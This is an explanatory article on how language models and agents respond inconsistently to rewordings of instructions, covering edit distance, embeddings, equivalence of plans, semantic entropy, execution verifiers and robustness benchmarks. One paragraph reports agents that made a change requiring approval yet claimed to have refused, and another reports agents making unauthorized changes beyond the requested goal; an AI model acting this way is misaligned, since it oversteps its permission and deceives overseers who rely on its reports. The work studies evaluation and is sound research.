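# Semantic Non-Robustness of Language Models: Similar Wording, Different Meaning, and Why Token-Level Guarantees Do Not Cover Plans

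## An instruction, a model and a plan: the background

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. It is semantically robust if its output depends on what the input means, however somebody happened to word it. Language models fall short of this in two ways: the output can change when a rewording leaves the meaning alone, and it can stay the same when a small edit reverses the meaning. The consequences are larger when the output is a series of actions. Take an agent, that is, a language model that can act through other software, and suppose its job is to manage the files on a server. It might receive any of these instructions:

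- A: "Delete the log files older than 30 days"
- B: "Delete the log files newer than 30 days"
- C: "Remove every log that was last written more than 30 days ago"

A log file is a program's record of what it has been doing. A and C look like different sentences, but they ask for the same deletion if a log file's age means the time since a program last wrote to it. B looks almost exactly like A but asks for the opposite, so an agent that obeys it deletes the recent logs and keeps the old ones.

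### Counting the edits

Edit distance measures how different two texts look. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) define it as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Their worked example uses letters, but the same calculation works on whole words, which are more convenient for instructions. Each insertion, deletion or substitution counts as one edit.

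Getting from A to B takes a single substitution, "newer" for "older". Getting from A to C takes eight edits:

| A | Delete | the | log | files | older | | | | than | 30 | days | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | Remove | every | log | that | was | last | written | more | than | 30 | days | ago |
| **Edit** | swap | swap | keep | swap | swap | insert | insert | insert | keep | keep | keep | insert |

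No shorter sequence of edits exists, because C has twelve words and only four of them ("log", "than", "30", "days") occur in A. The other eight must be inserted or substituted. For longer texts, a computer finds the minimum by filling in a grid. Each entry D[i, j] is the distance between the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other. It is the smallest of three numbers: D[i−1, j] + 1 (delete a word), D[i, j−1] + 1 (insert one), and D[i−1, j−1] plus 0 if the two current words match or 1 if they don't. Some authors count a substitution as 2, since it amounts to a deletion and an insertion. B is then 2 away from A and C is 12 away, so B is still closer.

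C is also eight edits from B, because B contains the same four shared words. The edit distances from C are therefore not enough to tell which of the other two instructions it restates.

Frias (2026) found the same pattern in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an audit of the checks that agent software uses to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Frias measured word overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. Reversals of an instruction had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful restatements about 0.06. (The same calculation gives 0.78 for A and B, and 0.25 for A and C.) The test sentences were few and came from one project, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the explanation for the gap probably does. People usually reverse an instruction by adding or swapping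 a word, and restate it by replacing most of the words.

### Tokens, embeddings and perturbations

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds that vocabulary from a large body of text. It starts with single characters (or bytes), then finds the most frequent adjacent pair and merges it into a new unit, and repeats these steps tens of thousands of times. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, with the text "set new new renew reset renew", the algorithm first joins "n" and "e", then joins "ne" and "w" to form "new".

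Vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens are common, and most ordinary English words are one token each. But the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o treats "anyhow" as one token in the middle of a sentence and as two when it is capitalized at the start. A sixteen-word Spanish recipe sentence becomes 33 tokens, while no word in its English translation splits. A one-word edit can therefore be one token edit or several, depending on the tokenizer, the language and the word's position. This matters when reading a token-level certificate, a proof that a model's output stays the same under a stated number of edits, because the unit for counting edits differs between proofs.

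The model then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The idea comes from linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear near the same words. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with "ongchoi", a word most English readers don't know. Anyone who sees it in sentences about garlic, rice and salty sauces, where "spinach" and "chard" also appear, will guess that it is a leafy green. A training procedure that positions words according to the words they appear with puts "ongchoi" near "spinach" for the same reason.

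Whole sentences can have embeddings too. A text embedding model converts a passage, up to some maximum length, into a fixed-length list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings u and v is u·v / (|u||v|). This is the cosine of the angle between them, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Which passages count as similar depends on the model's training data, so a model that places paraphrases close together may not place a question close to its answer.

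Opposites are a problem for this scheme. People use "good" and "bad" in much the same sentences, so the two words often end up near each other, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) point out in *The King is Naked*. "Older" and "newer" also appear in similar sentences, so they probably end up near each other too.

A perturbation is a change made to an input to test whether the output changes, or to make it change. In text, it can be a typing error, a swapped word or a complete rewording. Researchers also perturb embeddings directly by slightly changing their numbers. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska object that nearly all the points reached this way correspond to no word, so a model may pass or fail on inputs that nobody could type. For an agent, what matters is whether an edit changes the task. A meaning-preserving edit, such as the one from A to C, leaves the task the same, while a meaning-changing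 edit, such as the one from A to B, produces an instruction for a different task.

### From the instruction to the changed files

Between the instruction and any effect on the server lies a chain of components, the pipeline. Instruction A might pass through it like this:

1. **Retrieval.** Software searches a store of documents for anything relevant and adds it to the model's input. For A it might find a note that the logs are in the folder `/srv/logs`. Agents commonly search by comparing embeddings, so the wording of the instruction can already affect what the model gets to see.
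2. **Model.** The model receives the instruction, the retrieved note and a description of the available tools, and writes a request to use one of them. The request is still only text. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own."
3. **Parser.** Ordinary code reads the request and extracts the name of the tool and its arguments. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the application then sends the tool's server a message of the type `tools/call`.
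4. **Execution.** The tool runs. Anthropic lists `bash`, which executes typed commands, among the tools that run inside the user's own application. For A the command could be `find /srv/logs -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`, where `+30` selects files that have gone more than 30 whole days without a write.
5. **Effects.** The old logs are gone. The tool's result goes back to the model, which either makes another request or reports that it has finished.

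For instruction B, the correct command has `-30` instead of `+30`, a difference of one character. Both commands are well formed, so a parser that checks only form will accept either.

A plan is the sequence of actions or tool calls that the system produces to carry out an instruction. The plan for A above has one step. A more careful agent's plan might be to list the logs with their dates, copy the old ones to an archive, check the copies and only then delete the originals. The plan need not exist in full before the first action, since the model often chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

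A misreading can do more harm in an agent than in a single answer because later steps build on it. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists ways a tool call can go wrong (wrong tool, wrong arguments, wrong assumptions about what the tool does) and notes that one mistaken assumption can shape all later retrieval and planning. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) describes misread instructions affecting later actions in the same way. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) found that paraphrases tend to leave an agent's first action unchanged, while its reasoning drifts from the second step on. If the agent takes "older" to refer to a file's creation date, the list in the first step is wrong, and the later steps, even if carried out correctly, archive and delete the wrong files.

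### The oracle and the two failures

Calling any of this a failure requires a standard for what the agent should have done. The literature uses an oracle, an idealised judge that always knows what an input means and what the right response is. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska add that an oracle rejects inputs that don't belong to the task. If the task is to decide whether film reviews are positive, the oracle gives the right answer for every review and rejects a recipe. Nobody has such a judge, so Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used a panel of people when they studied images of handwritten digits, and accepted a new label only if more than 70% of the panel agreed on it. Instructions to an agent are harder to judge, because the right response also depends on what is on the server.

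Both failures are easy to define with an oracle. Let x be the original instruction and x′ the edited one. Let f(x) be what the system does and O(x) the correct behavior according to the oracle. Suppose the system handled x correctly.

- **Excess sensitivity:** O(x′) = O(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x). The right response stayed the same and the system's response changed.
- **Excess invariance:** O(x′) ≠ O(x), but f(x′) = f(x). The right response changed and the system's response stayed the same.

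With A as the original, the possibilities are these:

| | Output same as for A | Output changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning same (C)** | Correct: the agent deletes the old logs | Excess sensitivity: the agent deletes other files, or none |
| **Meaning changed (B)** | Excess invariance: the agent still deletes the old logs | Necessary: a correct agent now deletes the recent logs |

In the bottom right cell, the output must change, but a change alone is not enough. An agent that responds to B by deleting every log on the server has changed its output and is still wrong. A change also counts only if it is substantive, so deleting the same files in a different order is not a failure. Deciding when two instructions or two plans are really the same takes more care than this example needs.

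Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, found both failures in a neural network that answered technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system. They edited the users' messages and scored how well the technical verbs in the network's replies matched those in the original human replies. "Should-Not-Change" edits included paraphrases, while "Should-Change" edits added a negation or replaced a word with its opposite, such as "install" with "uninstall". On unedited messages the score was 5.94. Machine-written paraphrases lowered it to 4.25, although the right reply had not changed. Negation left it at 6.06 and opposites at 5.85, neither significantly different from 5.94, although the old reply was now wrong. This evidence is indirect, because the scores are low throughout and an equal score does not prove an identical reply.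 The evidence from a second system was clearer. That system played a game in which two programs had to find an item common to both their databases, and it withstood every edit that had worked on the Ubuntu network. Further tests showed that it ignored everything in the messages except the names of the database entries.

A model can react too much to small changes in its input or too little to changes that matter, and fixing one failure does not necessarily fix the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows this with a linear classifier, which multiplies its input by a matrix. The matrix's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it stretches any input, determines how far a small change in the input can move the output. The smallest singular value and the set of inputs that the matrix sends to zero determine which changes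 have little or no effect on the output. In a general matrix, the largest and smallest singular values are independent. Niu and Bansal encountered a similar problem in training. Showing the network the edited message with the old reply was enough for paraphrases, but for negations and opposites they had to add a separate penalty for giving the old reply to the new message.

Researchers first defined robustness for images, as stability of the output under small changes to the input. Much of the work on language then adopted this definition, with words in place of pixels. A small change to a photograph usually leaves its subject the same, but changing one word turns A into B. If a test demands the same output for every text within one edit of A, a model that correctly obeys B fails the test, and C is never tested.

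## When two instructions, or two plans, mean the same

In the server example, C ("Remove every log that was last written more than 30 days ago") means the same as A ("Delete the log files older than 30 days") only if "older" refers to when a file was last written. If it refers to when the file was created, the two instructions can cover different files, and an agent that responds to them differently has made no mistake. Counting failures therefore requires a definition of "same meaning" for both instructions and plans. Researchers use several definitions, which lead to different conclusions even in ordinary cases.

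### Three definitions for instructions

Under the strictest definition, two sentences mean the same if they have the same truth conditions, meaning they are true in exactly the same situations. An instruction is neither true nor false, but the statement that someone has carried it out is one or the other. Let Acc(x, s) be the set of outcomes that count as carrying out instruction x from starting state s. Two instructions x and x′ have the same truth conditions if Acc(x, s) = Acc(x′, s) for every possible s.

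A looser definition uses entailment. In research on language processing, one text entails another if a person reading the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. This is weaker than logical implication, because the reader may use common knowledge and context. Two texts then mean the same if each entails the other. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this can depend on context. The word "Paris" doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris" on its own, but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

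For agents, the most useful definition is looser still. Two instructions mean the same if a given agent, with its tools and in its setting, should do the same thing in response to both. In the notation above, Acc(x, s) = Acc(x′, s) only has to hold for the starting states the agent may face, and Acc now covers what the user wants done, even if the words don't literally ask for it. A meaning-preserving edit is one that preserves meaning in this sense.

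"Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" have different truth conditions. A plan need not be a subscription, and canceling often just stops the next renewal, while ending may mean cutting off the service today. In a chat with a video streaming company, though, most readers would infer each from the other. The two instructions set the same task if the customer has one subscription and the agent has one tool for stopping it. If the customer also pays for a device protection plan, "end my plan" is ambiguous, and a good agent asks which plan the customer means.

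Hints are a harder case. ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household chores, and *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* introduces a version of it with 226 instructions, each reworded in 29 ways. One rewording of "put a book in sidetable" is "the sidetable is currently missing a book". This describes the room without making a request, and it becomes false once the agent has carried out the command, but for a household robot the task is the same. Another rewording is "is the book in the sidetable yet?", which in most settings would call for an answer. An ALFWorld agent can only choose among household actions, so there the question works as a request.

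If "older" refers to creation, A entails C but C doesn't entail A. A log with no writes for 30 days is normally more than 30 days old, so A removes every log that C covers. But A also removes a log that a program created in January and still writes to every day, and C keeps it. On a server with no such log, both instructions select the same files.

| Pair | Same truth conditions | Mutual entailment | Same task |
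|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my subscription" / "End my plan" | No | Yes, in a chat with the provider | If the customer has only one plan |
| "Put a book in sidetable" / "The sidetable is currently missing a book" | No | No | Yes, for a household robot |
| A / C, if "older" refers to creation | No | No, only from A to C | If no log over 30 days old is still in use |

The "same task" definition fits what users care about, but it makes sameness depend on context as well as on the two texts. A rewording that somebody approved for one server or customer can therefore change the task for another.

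### A ladder for plans

Plans can also match more or less closely. Two plans may share:

1. their text;
2. their actions, once a parser has extracted them from the text;
3. their actions, but in another order;
4. the relevant end state, meaning the parts of the world that the task is about;
5. the relevant end state, the side effects, and the constraints that they keep or break.

Each of these pairs matches on one rung and fails to match on a neighboring one:

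| Two plans | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| `delete(folder="/srv/logs", days=30)` / `delete(days=30, folder="/srv/logs")` | Actions | Text |
| Delete `a.log`, then `b.log` / delete `b.log`, then `a.log` | Actions, ignoring order | Sequence of actions |
| Copy a log to the archive, then delete it / delete it, then try to copy it | Actions, ignoring order | End state |
| Pick up block B and put it on C / first lift C off A and put it back, then do the same | End state | Actions |
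| Delete the old logs / email a list of them to an outside address, then delete them | End state on the server | Side effects |

The pair with the blocks comes from *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, in which Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) study plans in a toy world of stackable blocks. One plan takes two actions and the other takes four, but the two extra actions cancel each other out. Armony et al. argue that comparing a model's plan with a single reference plan is "overly strict", since many different plans can be valid.

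The last rung is stricter than the one before it, so the rungs don't simply get looser from top to bottom. Changing the order of two deletions is harmless, but changing the order of a copy and a deletion destroys the data. The last rung is also the one that corresponds to plan-level meaning, which is what carrying out a plan from a given starting state does.

*Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (Porfirio, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) uses numerical versions of three of these comparisons to measure how closely a model's plans for a robot resemble a person's. The first counts the actions that occur in only one plan, |A−B| + |B−A|, and ignores order. The second is the edit distance between the two sequences, with whole actions in place of words. The third compares final states: 1 − |F_h − F_l| / |F_h − I|, where I is the initial state and F_h and F_l are the states after the human's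 and the model's plan.

These measures give very different results for the copy and the deletion. The plans contain the same actions, so the first measure is 0, a perfect match. The edit distance is 2. The final state can be described by two facts, whether the log is on the server and whether it is in the archive. The correct plan changes both facts, and the wrong plan ends up differing from it in one, so the similarity is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, which is high for a plan that loses the file. Graded scores like these are useful for ranking models, but not for deciding whether two plans are interchangeable.

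Like the "same task" definition, end-state equivalence depends on the starting state. If `a.log` and `b.log` are the only old logs today, a plan that deletes them by name has the same effect as one that finds and deletes all old logs. The two plans will have different effects next month, when other logs will be old.

### Checking by asking people

A panel of people is the nearest thing to an oracle, provided they get the right question and enough information. For the reworded ALFWorld instructions, three annotators who could see which objects the environment contained judged whether the two instructions in each of 328 pairs set the same task. A majority said yes for 98.8% of the pairs, and all three said yes for 88.1%. After a review of the 39 pairs that had split the annotators, 97.3% of all the pairs were judged to set the same task.

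All nine rejections came from swapped nouns, such as "saucepan" for "pot", "love apple" for "tomato" and "cackleberry" for "egg", and none came from hints or questions. The benchmark keeps such words on purpose because most of them are real, if archaic, synonyms. An agent's failure on "cackleberry" may reflect a small vocabulary more than excess sensitivity to wording. The annotators belonged to the research group. They didn't know any model's results, but ordinary users might have rejected more of the rare words.

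### Checking by entailment

People are slow and expensive, so much of the literature automates the mutual entailment test. Its best-known use is semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer. The method of Kuhn and colleagues works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with one member of every existing cluster. A small model trained to recognize entailment reads both answers, each together with the question, and outputs "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". It does so once in each direction.
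3. If both directions give "entailment", the answer joins the cluster. If it fits no cluster, it starts a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers within each cluster c, and compute the entropy −Σ p(c) log p(c) over clusters.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Clustering the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 answers by hand and found that the entailment test was right for 92.7% on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder comparison on questions with several correct answers, where the clusters agreed with one human annotator's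 groups on 84–85% of pairs.

Comparing with only one member per cluster is safe if equivalence is transitive, meaning that whenever a matches b and b matches c, a matches c. True synonymy is transitive, but an entailment model's judgments are not guaranteed to be, so the clusters can depend on which answer came first. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also compares each answer with a single representative. In some of its experiments, it also cuts each pair of answers to 100 tokens in total. Short answers such as "Paris" fit within that limit, but the one important difference between two plans could easily come after the cut.

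The test tends to err by splitting equivalent answers. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence. Entailment models gave them an average similarity of only 0.29 on a scale where 1 means equivalent. Some splits are debatable. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a case where the method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm worked as intended, though the difference probably didn't matter to the person asking.

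One remedy is to accept entailment in only one direction, as *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) does when one answer merely adds information to another. This is reasonable for trivia but dangerous for instructions. Deleting every log also deletes the logs older than 30 days, so a one-way test could treat "Delete every log" as a restatement of A.

Farquhar and colleagues note that equivalence is harder to apply to long passages with many claims, which might agree only in part. They handle biographies by breaking them into single facts and testing each one separately. The steps of a plan are hard to test separately because the effect of each step depends on the steps before it.

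### Checking by embeddings or by a language model

Embedding similarity takes less compute than entailment and makes the opposite error. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact, such as replacing Paris with Madrid. The original and altered answers contradicted each other, but their average cosine similarity was 0.91. A threshold that accepts ordinary paraphrases would probably accept many of these pairs too. McCabe and colleagues also tried clustering by embeddings, and agreement with their annotator ranged from 66% to 82% depending on the settings. Hoche and colleagues got better results by training an embedding model that takes both the question and the answer as input, so that it can learn which differences matter.

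A large language model can also judge whether two texts mean the same. Tran (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of texts in *perturber*, a tool for rewording test inputs. The model accepted every change of layout and 74% of word-level edits such as typos and synonyms. It accepted only 15% of the edits that Tran had included as deliberate changes of content, so it does distinguish these from rewordings. But it also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is almost certainly a different question.

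The judge made a different kind of error on JSON schemas, which specify the form that data must have. Reordering a schema's entries doesn't change which data are valid, yet the judge tended to report a changed meaning. Tool calls are similar structured text, so this is a reason to be careful about using such judges on plans. However, Tran's pairs came from only six original texts, and very few were schemas. LLM judges also disagree with one another.

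A judge that reads a transcript also depends on the agent's own account of its actions. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested agents on a task where they had to stop and wait for approval before making a change. One family of models made the change but reported that it had refused. Grading from the transcript would count those runs as safe refusals, and only a comparison of the database before and after showed that the models had made the change.

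### Checking by execution

The most direct way to compare two plans is to run both from the same starting state in a test environment and have a program, the verifier, inspect the results. This settles questions that the text of the plans can't. But a verifier checks only what it was written to check, and for most verifiers that is the requested outcome and little else. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its own tests pass an agent that creates the requested record and then a second, unwanted one. Verifiers can also be too narrow. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) calls fixed checks brittle because they don't account for the different routes agents take through a task.

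Testing for the last rung of the ladder requires a written list of which changes are allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides one for each of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, along with a separate list of goal conditions. If the user asks to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and the agent cancels the whole series, it meets the goal but makes an unauthorized change. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal included at least one unauthorized change. That figure is partly due to how the paper scored deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On those, any change was unauthorized and the goal could count as met automatically. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%, so a verifier that checked only the goal would have wrongly treated about one successful run in 25 as equivalent to one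 with no unauthorized changes.

An agent can produce different plans from the same instruction. In Khurdi's experiments, no task led to damage on every run. Among 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage at least once, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time. One run per wording is therefore weak evidence of whether two wordings lead to the same behavior.

### ReliabilityBench

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combines several of these ideas in a test of agents. A task consists of a description d in ordinary language, a starting state S₀, a set of tools T, and a verifier v. The agent reads the description and makes a series of tool calls, which result in a final state S_f. The verifier takes S₀ and S_f and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, and the database contains one flight at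 500 and one at 300. The verifier checks that the cheaper flight has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name.

Gupta tests rewordings by adapting metamorphic testing, which checks software by comparing two outputs when nobody knows the correct one. For example, a tester can check that a program returns the same sine for 0.7 and π − 0.7 without knowing what that sine is. Gupta's version, an action metamorphic relation, consists of a transformation φ that rewrites the task description and a relation ψ that should hold between the final states. In most cases the requirement is v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀), where S′_f is the final state after the rewritten description. The agent may take different steps, as long as the verifier returns the same result.

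This condition is weaker than requiring the same end state. Two runs can satisfy it even if they fail in completely different ways, or if both succeed but have different side effects. For example, an agent that booked both flights for Bob would pass the check described above. Khurdi likewise criticizes ReliabilityBench for not scoring changes outside the task.

The transformations include synonyms, paraphrases, reordered constraints, new date formats, irrelevant additions ("distractors") and mid-task corrections. Some depend on the setting. For example, replacing "2024-01-15" with "tomorrow" preserves the task only if the instruction is given on January 14, 2024.

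Gupta used 20 tasks, five each from scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Two agent designs attempted every task twice in each setting. Each setting combined one of three levels of rewording (none, light or medium) with one of two levels of artificial faults, such as tool timeouts (none, or roughly one call in six). That makes 480 runs per model, or 160 at each level of rewording. Success fell from 96.9% on the original descriptions to 88.1% at the medium level with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 95.0% to 88.8% with GPT-4o.

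Gemini's successes fell by 14, from 155 runs to 141. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would be about 3 to 14 percentage points, but the same 20 tasks recur throughout, so this is only a rough guide. Half the runs at each level also included faults. Both models are now several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from paraphrase. The medium level does more than restate the request. It adds distractors, which the agent must ignore, and mid-task corrections, which require it to revise what it has already understood. Gupta also describes the levels inconsistently. The definitions reserve paraphrase for a heavy level that the experiments never reached, while the description of the experiments includes it at the medium level. The light level provides better evidence that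 wording alone matters, because the steepest part of the decline occurred there and it had only synonyms, date formats and reordered constraints.

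## Same meaning, different answer

The effect of wording is easier to isolate when a model only has to answer a question, because we only need to compare two short answers. Suppose someone pastes in a list of log files with the date each was last written and asks, "Which of these are more than 30 days old?" Asking "Which of these were last written more than 30 days ago?" should produce the same list. If it doesn't, the model has shown excess sensitivity.

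### Counting changed answers

Zhang and Guo measure excess sensitivity with an inconsistency rate. Ask a model N questions, then ask each one again in new words:

IR = (1/N) Σ 1[a′ᵢ ≠ aᵢ]

Here aᵢ is the answer to the original question i, a′ᵢ is the answer to the reworded one, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The formula only compares the model's answers with each other, so it doesn't require knowing the right ones. A model that makes the same mistake twice counts as consistent. Accuracy doesn't reflect changes that cancel out. If a rewording corrects five answers in a hundred and makes five others wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the inconsistency rate is at least 10%.

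The rate needs a baseline, because a model's answer can also change when the prompt is identical. A model normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, though rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran the same prompts five times and measured agreement with Fleiss' κ. This is (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. κ was 0.89 with the temperature almost at zero and 0.39 at 0.7, a common setting.

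Suppose a model changes 12% of its answers when asked the same questions again and 15% when asked paraphrases of them. Only the difference of 3 percentage points is due to wording. Someone who tested only the paraphrases would attribute all 15% to wording and overstate its effect fivefold.

Subtracting the baseline can also mislead, as Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, explain. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives answer k to the original wording, and qₖ the probability that it gives answer k to the new one. Two runs of the original agree with probability Σpₖ², two runs of the new wording with probability Σqₖ², and one run of each with probability Σpₖqₖ. The excess disagreement is then

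½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) − Σpₖqₖ = ½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

If a model always answers yes to one wording and no to the other, the excess is 1, or 100 points. If it answers yes 60% of the time to one and 40% to the other, the excess is only 0.04, so noise hides sensitivity to wording even though the most likely answer flips in both cases. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It repeated its rating 63.0% of the time when the instruction was identical and 62.8% when the wording changed. The excess is almost zero, but the ratings are not robust. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from cases where reruns agree less than 90% of the time.

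The formula also shows that the expected excess is above zero whenever a rewording shifts the probabilities at all. A model that computes probabilities from the exact text will almost inevitably be somewhat sensitive to wording, so what matters is how sensitive it is.

### Which edits change answers

Zhang and Guo tested which kinds of rewording change answers most. They used ten models, three question sets (school arithmetic, competition mathematics, and questions that require combining several documents) and two scaffolds (procedures built around a model). One scaffold had the model write out its reasoning before answering, and the other had it alternate between reasoning and actions. Including some extra runs, they tested 68 combinations of model, question set and scaffold, using about 11,150 reworded versions of 1,530 questions.

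Some edits reworded the question, either by paraphrasing all of it or by replacing two or three words with synonyms. Others changed its presentation by reordering sentences, altering the layout or inserting a distractor. Paraphrases alter far more characters than layout changes do, so Zhang and Guo sorted the versions by edit distance and compared equal numbers from each size range. Rewording changed answers 19.7 points more often than presentation edits of matched size, and the gap was positive in 64 of the 68 combinations. Three other measures of edit size gave similar gaps.

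The experiment has no baseline for how often answers change when the same prompt is rerun. Random disagreement raises both groups' rates, so it mostly cancels out in the gap between them, but how far either rate exceeds what reruns alone would produce is unknown.

A more serious problem is that the paraphrases may not have kept their meaning. Zhang and Guo intended all five kinds of edit to preserve it. Fixed rules produced the presentation edits, and a program checked that numbers, units and question words survived. The paraphrases and synonyms came from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and the slightly larger Qwen2.5-7B accepted them if it judged that a correct solution would still give the same answer. If the 3B model dropped a condition that affected the answer to an arithmetic problem and the 7B model missed it, a model that answered both versions correctly would count as inconsistent. Such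 mistakes would mainly affect the paraphrase group and so widen the gap. Without human checks of the paraphrases, it is hard to know by how much.

Other results in the paper also suggest that 19.7 points is too high as a general estimate:

- Outside the Qwen family, the gap was 11.1 points. This implies an average of about 40 points for the 20 Qwen combinations, which used small models from the same family that wrote and checked the paraphrases.
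- When a model from another company re-judged a sample of the decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations.
- Zhang and Guo predicted that the gap would appear when a capable model works on problems within its reach. They tested this on a model they had held back, Qwen2.5-14B, and the gap where they expected one was 1.1 points.
- The 28 earlier combinations on which they had based that prediction showed a positive gap in only 14 cases, which is hard to square with 64 out of 68.

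Zhang and Guo's evidence that reasoning drifts after a stable first action comes from 1,800 runs of that 14B model. From the second step to the fourth, the model's written reasoning was 6 to 9 points less similar to the original after a paraphrase than after a presentation edit. Part of this difference may come from vocabulary, since a model that repeats the question's words will write different text after a paraphrase even if its reasoning is the same. In the ten-model experiment, paraphrases made the divergence last longer on school arithmetic, but not clearly on the other two benchmarks.

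### Synonyms and sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test that separates changes of words from changes of grammar. It covers 23 models, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, and three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU), questions whose answers appear in a given passage (SQuAD), and clinical cases that require free-form answers (AMEGA). For the lexical version, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, a parser identified which grammatical changes a sentence allowed, such as active to passive, and Llama then made one of them. All the tested models ran at temperature zero.

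| Average drop in score | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, in points) | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer, in points) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of language. However, one of their examples suggests another explanation for the large drop on MMLU. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow's ideas, the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changes it to "Ladder of necessities" and changes another option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, and a name stops referring to its theory when its words are replaced with synonyms. A psychology student might hesitate over the new version too. The researchers prompted Llama to keep technical terms, but they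 report no human check of whether it did.

The syntactic edits keep the original words, so they are better evidence of the effect of edits that really preserve meaning. Their effect on MMLU was small, though statistically significant for most models.

Model size had no consistent effect on the drop in accuracy. On MMLU, larger models lost more, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of size and the drop, but on the other two benchmarks larger models tended to lose less. The smallest models probably account for much of the MMLU correlation. Two of them scored at or below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options, so they had little accuracy to lose. The models that scored above 60% all lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points.

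de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, also studied size, and argue that smaller models are often the more stable ones. They gave seven models 19 problems in science, mathematics and economics. Each problem came in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, reordered, lengthened, shortened, framed as an academic exercise, framed as a business task, and "contrastive", which adds a comparison with another scenario or a common misconception. They scored each solution by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a reference solution, and called a response stable if the score moved by less than 0.05.

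| Family | Stable responses, smaller model | Stable responses, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30B, 235B) | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 (70B, 405B) | 50.7% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss (20B, 120B) | 27.0% | 64.5% |

By this measure, the smaller model was more stable only in the Qwen3 family. The Hermes results also fit the claim if we use the average size of the score change instead, but the gpt-oss results contradict it on both measures.

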